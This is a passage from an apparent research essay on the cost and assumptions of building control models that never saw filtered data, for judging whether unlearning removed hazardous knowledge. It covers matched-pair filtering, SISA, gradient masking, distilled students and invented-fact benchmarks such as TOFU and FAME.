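Filtering adds little to these costs. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier used about 0.83% as many operations as training. The whole filtering process took a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is around a tenth of the chip time that Denain and Wu's assumptions imply for training one model, so filtering's share of the cost may be larger than its share of the operations. The chips may have sat idle for part of that time, because the word list runs on ordinary processors.

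Filtering takes less compute relative to pretraining as models grow, because the filter does the same work on a page regardless of the size of the model trained on it. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would need about 0.18% as many operations as pretraining.

A developer that already plans to filter its product's training data will have a filtered model at almost no extra cost. It still needs an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to show that its tests can detect the knowledge, and that model costs as much to train as the product.

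### Filling the gap that the filter leaves

Even if a developer pays for a full control, it may differ from the original in more than the withheld material. One reason is that filtering shortens the training text. If the developer doesn't replace the removed text, the control gets less training. If the developer repeats other text, the control learns that text better than the original did, and if the developer adds new text, the control learns material that wasn't in the original's training data.

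O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little text in pretraining. In the final stage of training the weak-filter model, they replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science about the same, but it probably also gave the model extra training on harmless biology that shares vocabulary with hazardous biology, which could help it guess the answers to hazardous questions.

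Filtering the data for a larger model could require far more replacement text. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If a filter removed the same share of Kimi K2's training text, the developer would have to replace about 1.3 trillion tokens, more than twice the *Deep Ignorance* training set. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic could draw on a larger pool of text for their filtered models, but a developer that already trains its best model on nearly all the good text it can find has no such pool.

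### Material that returns through other models

Withheld knowledge can also re-enter the training data through synthetic text, which developers generate with other models. *Kimi K2* describes a large-scale system for generating examples of a model using tools. If the model that writes the examples was trained on the withheld documents, it may paraphrase some of their content. The developer would have to filter the synthetic text as carefully as the web pages, or regenerate it with a model that was never trained on the material.

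Some of this text comes from other companies' models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A control for a model trained on them would have to account for any information in Claude's answers. Text from other models can also enter training data through web pages written by AI. Denain and Wu mention a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they consider this very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers, since GLM-5 could have learned to do this from web pages. Hazardous facts could also reach a model in either way.

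*Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another, is harder to filter. The developers of K2-Horizon trained their smallest model on mathematics, then code, then mathematics and code again. They trained two specialists from the resulting model, one in following instructions and one in science and engineering. They then merged the specialists' weights and refined the result with on-policy distillation from several teachers. In this method, the student writes an answer and learns from the probabilities the teachers give to each token.

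A filter that searches documents for hazardous passages can't inspect this kind of teaching, because the teachers pass on their knowledge through the probabilities they assign to the student's own words. To be sure that a control never received the withheld material, the developer would have to retrain the teachers without it too. Each teacher as large as the student would require another full training run.

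### Repeating the later stages

If a developer pretrains the control but leaves out the later stages, the control will be worse than the original at following instructions, using tools and reasoning at length. A test that requires any of these abilities would then show a gap between the two models even if neither had any hazardous knowledge.

Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, has become a large part of training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training.

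Reinforcement learning also makes an exact repeat impossible. A developer can show two models the same documents in the same order during pretraining, as Yang and Yeung did. But in reinforcement learning, each model learns from its own attempts, and these will differ between the control and the original even if the developer gives both the same tasks.

The recipe may not suit the control either. The K2-Horizon developers first applied their mathematics recipe to a version of the smallest model saved late in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model's answers became less varied, which gave reinforcement learning few distinct answers to compare. The developers fixed this by alternating mathematics with code. A control could have a similar problem even if the original did not. Its developer would then have to either keep a recipe that works badly on the control or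 change it and add another difference between the models.

All of this assumes the developer still has the original data and knows the order in which the model saw it, since order can affect how a model unlearns. By the time someone asks for a control, the developer may have deleted some of the text or lost the right to use it. Outsiders are usually worse off. Moonshot published the weights and code of its Kimi K3 model but not the training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, so nobody else can repeat the training. EleutherAI published the training text for the *Deep Ignorance* models, so other researchers can build more controls for them.

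### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI states in its model card for *gpt oss* that it filtered the model's training text. To use a model with this kind of disclosure as a reference for calibrating a test, a tester would also need an estimate of what the filter missed and an unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained matched pairs of language models for an experiment. They reported the models' scores and the filter threshold they chose, and said their classifier was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They didn't report the size of the language models or the share of text that the filter removed, so outsiders can't work out what the pairs cost. They also didn't say whether Anthropic had used the filter for any Claude model it released.

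Companies that keep their weights private have less reason to pay for a control, because they can respond to uncertainty with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Neither company had to show that its model lacked the knowledge to take these precautions, and both can monitor how people use the models and tighten the safeguards later.

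Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot also disclosed how well a similar version performed when the data was not removed.

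*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choice. The targets include the Linux kernel, and their usual defenses are switched on. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version trained on filtered data solved 81.0%.

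Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts probably makes the versions look more alike than they are. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% without filtering and 43% with it. The filtered model could still exploit most of the flaws within three attempts, and it did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

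The filtered version isn't a never-exposed model, though, because both versions started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and according to Maier, Moonshot removed the security data only from mid-training and reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of security data in those later stages, and can't show how well a model would do if it had never read about security.

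Moonshot didn't need to show that, because it justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with what other models could already do. It said that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Thinking Machines made the same kind of argument for releasing Inkling.

The 81% may reflect techniques Kimi K3 remembers from pretraining, or it may reflect an ability to work out the attacks from the source code using general programming skill. A better filter could have removed the remembered techniques, but it could not remove the ability to work out attacks without making the model worse at programming. To find out which explanation is right, Moonshot would have to pretrain Kimi K3 again without the security text and then repeat the later training stages.

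## Smaller, partial and synthetic substitutes

A developer that can't afford a second frontier training run can use cheaper methods to estimate what a model that never saw the data would do. Each method replaces part of that training run with an assumption.

### Matched pairs at several small sizes

One option is to train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several small sizes, run the absence test on all of them, and extrapolate the results to the real model's size. Developers usually increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size. A pair at a tenth of the full size therefore takes about 2% of the computation of one full run, and adding pairs at a thirtieth and a hundredth of the size raises the total to about 2.2%.

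The developer can extend the curve for the unfiltered models to full size and compare the prediction with the original model's real score. The curve for the filtered models supplies the false-positive floor, but the developer can't check it this way because no full-size filtered model exists.

A floor measured on small models is probably too low for a large one. A larger filtered model can use more clues in the questions, infer more from permitted text, and may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples. On a multiple-choice test, small models may stay near 25% until they can do any of this, so it is hard to predict a later rise from their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtered models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters score 26%, 27%, 29% and 33%. A straight line fitted to these scores, with model size on a log scale, predicts 37% at 300 billion parameters. But the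 margin over guessing has doubled at each step, and if it keeps doubling, the prediction is 57%. An unlearned model of that size that scores 45% would be above the first predicted floor and below the second.

Researchers who choose training data face a similar problem when they use small models to predict which text will help a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters generally rose and fell together across the collections, although the small models used 175 times less computation. On some tests this held even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. A developer comparing pairs of small models should therefore measure loss as well as accuracy, since a filter's effect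 may show up in the loss first.

The exceptions matter for absence tests because they include factual question answering. Models with 40 million parameters tracked the large ones poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, and even the 57-million-parameter models were less reliable on individual SQuAD questions than on HellaSwag. A strong correlation also shows only that the same text helps both sizes, and doesn't give the large model's score, which is needed to set a floor.

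Training settings can change the result too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web collection, one with more duplicates removed. Which version looked better depended on which of two similar learning rates they used. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

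change in test loss ≈ −(learning rate × alignment) + (learning rate² ÷ 2) × curvature

Alignment measures how far a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss, and curvature measures how the slope of the test loss changes along that step. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature term can reverse the ranking of two datasets. At a very low rate, it almost vanishes, and the small model's ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned model with a billion parameters. This could help a developer choose between two filters with little compute. But a model trained at such a low rate learns very little, so its score can't serve as a floor.

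Trends with model size also depend on the measure. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, but in *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly less fine-tuning to catch up. A developer would therefore have to fit a separate curve for each absence test.

### Retraining part of the data or part of the run

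Another way to save money is to arrange the original training so that little of it has to be repeated. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Each model receives its part in slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before every slice. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that received it, starting from the copy saved just before the slice containing that record.

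This is real retraining, so the retrained model has never seen the deleted record. It works well for removing one person's data but badly for removing a whole subject. If 100 hazardous documents fall at random among 20 parts, the chance that any particular part contains none of them is about 0.6%, so the developer will probably have to retrain all 20 models. Putting every hazardous document in one part would avoid this, but the developer would have to identify them before training, as with a filter. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) notes that methods with provable guarantees tend to reduce accuracy considerably or require major changes to training. A SISA reference would therefore be a poor match for an original model trained in the ordinary way.

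For an ordinary model, the developer can restart from a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and filter the text from that point on. If the forget set entered training only after the checkpoint, as a dataset licensed late in development might, the restarted model was never exposed to it and serves as a full control. Hazardous web pages, however, are usually spread throughout pretraining. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of about 410 million documents, so a model restarted from the midpoint of pretraining would already have trained on about 17 million flagged documents.

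Later training on clean text may not erase what those documents taught. Luo and colleagues found that a model's activations can still represent rules long after the rules disappear from its output. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a filter that started 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as one used from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model had almost its full cloze score before the final training stage began, so filtering only that stage would have achieved even less. *DETER* found that active suppression can start late and still slow relearning, but suppression counteracts knowledge the model already has, whereas a filter only keeps it from learning more. A restarted model therefore resembles one trained with a leaky filter, and sets the floor too high.

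Retraining from scratch and stopping early avoids this exposure but leaves the model undertrained. Georgiev and colleagues compared this shortcut, on image classifiers, with fine-tuning the original network to imitate a retrained one. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while a network trained from scratch needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set.

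### Confining a topic to removable weights

A developer who plans ahead can get both controls from one training run. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each training example can change, so that a capability collects in one region of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues refined this into *selective gradient masking*. In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units in each layer for biology. Training then worked as follows:

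1. On articles labeled as biology, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On a random tenth of the other articles, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On all remaining articles, training is normal.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The model before the last step has learned biology and can serve as the positive control, while the model after that step substitutes for a filtered model. Training this way made the model learn general knowledge about 6% less efficiently, which adds far less compute than a second training run would.

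The method also works when the classifier misses some text. Once the reserved weights specialize in a topic, unlabeled text on that topic mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with their bilingual children's stories, leaving 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas with a filter all of it would have leaked. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

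The Wikipedia model also did well in relearning tests. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology, the same as a model trained with the wider filter, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 50.

These results don't show that the remaining weights are equivalent to a filtered model's. Ordinary training steps used them together with the reserved weights, and they may have come to depend on those weights, so deletion could damage the model's general ability as well as remove knowledge. The final model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, and a slightly higher loss on general text than the unfiltered one. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, its relearning curve eventually merged with that of the narrowly filtered model. Some of its early resistance to relearning may therefore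 have come from general weakness, and a floor set with such a model could be too low. The researchers also measured only loss, because their models were too small for tests like WMDP.

Masking has to begin before the model learns the topic. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. With masking alone, hazardous text could change only the experts set aside for it. After the researchers removed those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because masking had not affected the knowledge already in the original experts. The full method adds two mechanisms to move that knowledge and then a cleanup stage, so it produces an unlearned model, which can't serve as an independent reference.

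### A new model trained on an unlearned model's outputs

Distillation can produce a model that keeps none of the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. Their control was a model trained only on the English half.

They first trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until the two gave almost the same predictions. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A network that started from random weights and imitated the same control learned Korean at about the control's speed. They saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. A model can match a never-exposed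 model's outputs almost perfectly and still have weights that let it relearn the removed knowledge faster.

In practice, a developer who needs a substitute has no control model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues trained a new network, the student, on the outputs of an unlearned model, the teacher. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control. The benefit depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less after RMU than after a method that pushed the teacher toward giving all answers equal probability. RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the other method.

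Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α (alpha) destroys more of the old weights and takes more training to repair, while β (beta) sets the size of the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as the control did and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained two-billion-parameter model, in tests with the WMDP questions. Relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.88 points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

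The student is of limited use as a reference because it copies its teacher's answers. If the unlearned model still gives a hazardous answer a probability of 40%, the student will learn to do the same, and comparing the two won't expose the problem. If unlearning made the right answer unnaturally improbable, the student will copy that too. The comparison is more useful for probes and fine-tuning, which test for knowledge in the teacher's weights that doesn't show in its outputs. Even for these tests, the student can't strictly be called a model that never saw the data, because the distillation text is unlabeled and can include Korean documents. On those documents, though, the student learns the teacher's suppressed predictions instead of the real next words.

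### Predicting a retrained model's outputs

For a test that uses only a model's answers, it may be enough to predict what a retrained model would answer. Georgiev and colleagues assume that each training example adds a fixed amount to the model's output on a given test example. They estimate these amounts by training many networks on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear equation to the results. The prediction is then:

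retrained output ≈ original output − total contribution of the forget set

Suppose the output is the margin by which a network prefers the correct class. If the original network's margin is 4 and the forget set contributed 3, a network retrained without that set should have a margin of about 1. On CIFAR-10, outputs predicted this way closely matched those of actually retrained networks. These predictions give an unlearning method a target for each example, so it is less likely to stop too early or go too far.

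For a random forget set, it was enough to know how much each example affected the network's prediction on that same example. This was not enough for forget sets of related examples, because removing one picture also changes predictions on similar ones. A body of hazardous knowledge would consist of related examples. Documents that repeat the same fact could also break the assumption that each example's contribution is fixed, for the same reason that they distort influence scores.

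The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The estimates took between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained networks. The researchers could reuse them for new forget sets, but nobody could train that many language models of even moderate size. TRAK, which estimates contributions from gradients, used about a thousandth of the computation but gave worse results. Smaller networks might reduce the computation further. In an experiment on ImageNet images, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated contributions with networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target, and the correlation between predicted and actual losses fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. But 0.21 is already low, partly because chance in training limits how predictable a network can be.

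A prediction also has no activations to probe and no weights to fine-tune. The developer could fine-tune the original model to match the predicted outputs. Georgiev and colleagues did this successfully by their measure, which compares outputs. But the experiment with English and Korean shows why the resulting model wouldn't be a reference for relearning tests.

### People who don't exist

A tester can write questions whose answers no model could have learned, instead of removing real knowledge from a reference model. TOFU's invented authors are the standard example. Yang and Yeung screen unlearned models with facts the models were never taught, so they don't need a retrained model for comparison. This approach needs very few resources, but it assumes that a model treats invented facts as it would treat real facts it had never read.

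*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 1,000 fictional actors and directors divided equally among five languages. Each person has 20 facts, with one question per fact, which makes 20,000 questions. One version assigns whole people to be retained, forgotten or never taught. The other divides up each person's facts, so a model may have to forget someone's address but keep their first film.

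The researchers drew names, hobbies, birthplaces and other details from outside lists to stop the language model that wrote the biographies from relying on stereotypes. This should reduce the clues in the questions but not remove them. For example, one person with an Italian name was born in an Italian city, so a model that knew nothing about the person could still narrow down the birthplace, though it couldn't guess the phone number. A floor measured on birthplaces would therefore be too high for phone numbers.

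*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on this dataset. Entrants received unlearned models and had to decide whether each person or fact had been retained, forgotten or never taught. The organizers report that eight teams registered, that they received more than 50 valid submissions, and that single facts were harder to classify than people.

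Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, trained simple classifiers on how confident the model was at each word of its answer. The scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. For whole people, the classifiers scored 0.318 with a one-billion-parameter model and 0.328 with a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.281 and 0.286 for the official baseline. For single facts, they scored 0.288 and 0.284. These scores are low, since guessing at random among three equally common categories gives about 0.33, and always answering "retained" would give 0.29 if three-quarters of the people had been retained.

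If a detector scores poorly at separating forgotten facts from never-taught ones, the detector could be weak or the unlearning could have worked, because no method could tell the two apart after perfect unlearning. A fairer test is whether the detector can separate retained facts from the other two categories.

### Harry Potter against invented authors

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used invented people to calibrate an activation test. They took 96 questions and answers about Harry Potter as known material and 100 from TOFU as unknown material. They also made a version of each with different names, for instance replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden". They then subtracted the model's activations for the renamed version from those for the original, to cancel out the effect of wording and leave what the model associates with the name.

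They divided each set of differences into ten batches, averaged each batch, and measured how much the ten averages scattered. One measure is the average squared distance between their directions, which is 0 if they all point the same way and 2 if they are all at right angles to each other. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge lines up differences that would otherwise be scattered.

Across ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, all nine measures separated Harry Potter from TOFU. The strongest, based on squared cosines between the averages, had an effect size of 21.5, meaning the average gap was 21.5 times the standard deviation across models. That number depends heavily on the analysis, because each measure was taken at the layer where it separated the two sets best. In three other analyses of the same contrast, with nine models, the same measure had effect sizes of 0.49,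 0.92 and 1.65. At one fixed layer, the gap was reversed in two of the ten models.

The separation may also have little to do with knowledge. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, so the same few names recur with the same replacements, whereas a random sample of 100 TOFU questions covers about 80 authors, each with a different replacement. Repeatedly subtracting "Alex Ryden" from "Harry Potter" would give similar differences even in a model whose training data contained neither name.

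If scatter measured knowledge, models that know more about Harry Potter should show a larger gap between the two sets. The table shows four of the ten models, with scatter measured as squared distance at the fixed layer.

| Model | Correct Harry Potter answers | Scatter, Harry Potter | Scatter, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.2% | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
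| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.3% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Of the ten models, Gemma 2B answered the fewest questions correctly and had the largest gap, while Qwen2.5 14B answered the most and had the smallest. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't prove that scatter is unrelated to knowledge, because the model families differ in other ways. The measure may instead reflect how familiar a name is, since a model can recognize Harry Potter from millions of web pages and still fail most questions about the plot.

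Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other Harry Potter questions and with Star Wars questions, and both sets separated from TOFU. Both are about famous fictional worlds with recurring names, so the separation could still be explained by fame, repetition, or the difference between questions about a plot and questions about an author's life.

A better check would be to fine-tune a model on TOFU and measure scatter on the same questions before and after, so that only the model's knowledge changes and the names, wording and type of question stay the same. The *Deep Ignorance* pairs already provide a true reference for hazardous biology, although Peleg and colleagues write that none exists because pretraining a model without a concept is too expensive. Until someone runs such a test, results on invented authors show that the method can tell two sets of questions apart, but not that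 it detects knowledge.

### What each substitute costs and assumes

The costs in the table are for obtaining the reference, and exclude the absence test itself.

| Substitute | Cost | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small matched pairs | About 2% of a full run for pairs up to a tenth of full size | The floor follows the same curve at larger sizes | The smallest models tracked large ones poorly on factual questions |
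| SISA | Retraining every part that contains the data | The data sits in few parts | A scattered topic forces retraining of nearly everything |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The rest of the run | The model had not yet learned the topic | Filtering from 40% onward was a tenth as effective |
| Selective gradient masking | About 6% less efficient training, planned in advance | The topic stays in the reserved weights, and deleting them does no other damage | Masking alone left a pretrained model at 68.4% on WMDP |
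| Distilled student | About a full run, or 60% to 80% of one from damaged weights | The teacher's outputs do not carry the knowledge | A weak teacher gave a less resistant student |
| Predicted outputs | 1,000 to 40,000 small training runs, or far fewer with gradient estimates | Each example contributes a fixed amount | Matching a control's outputs did not match its relearning speed |
| Invented facts | Little or no training | Invented and real facts are equally easy to guess and similar in style | Scatter was lowest in the model that knew least about Harry Potter |
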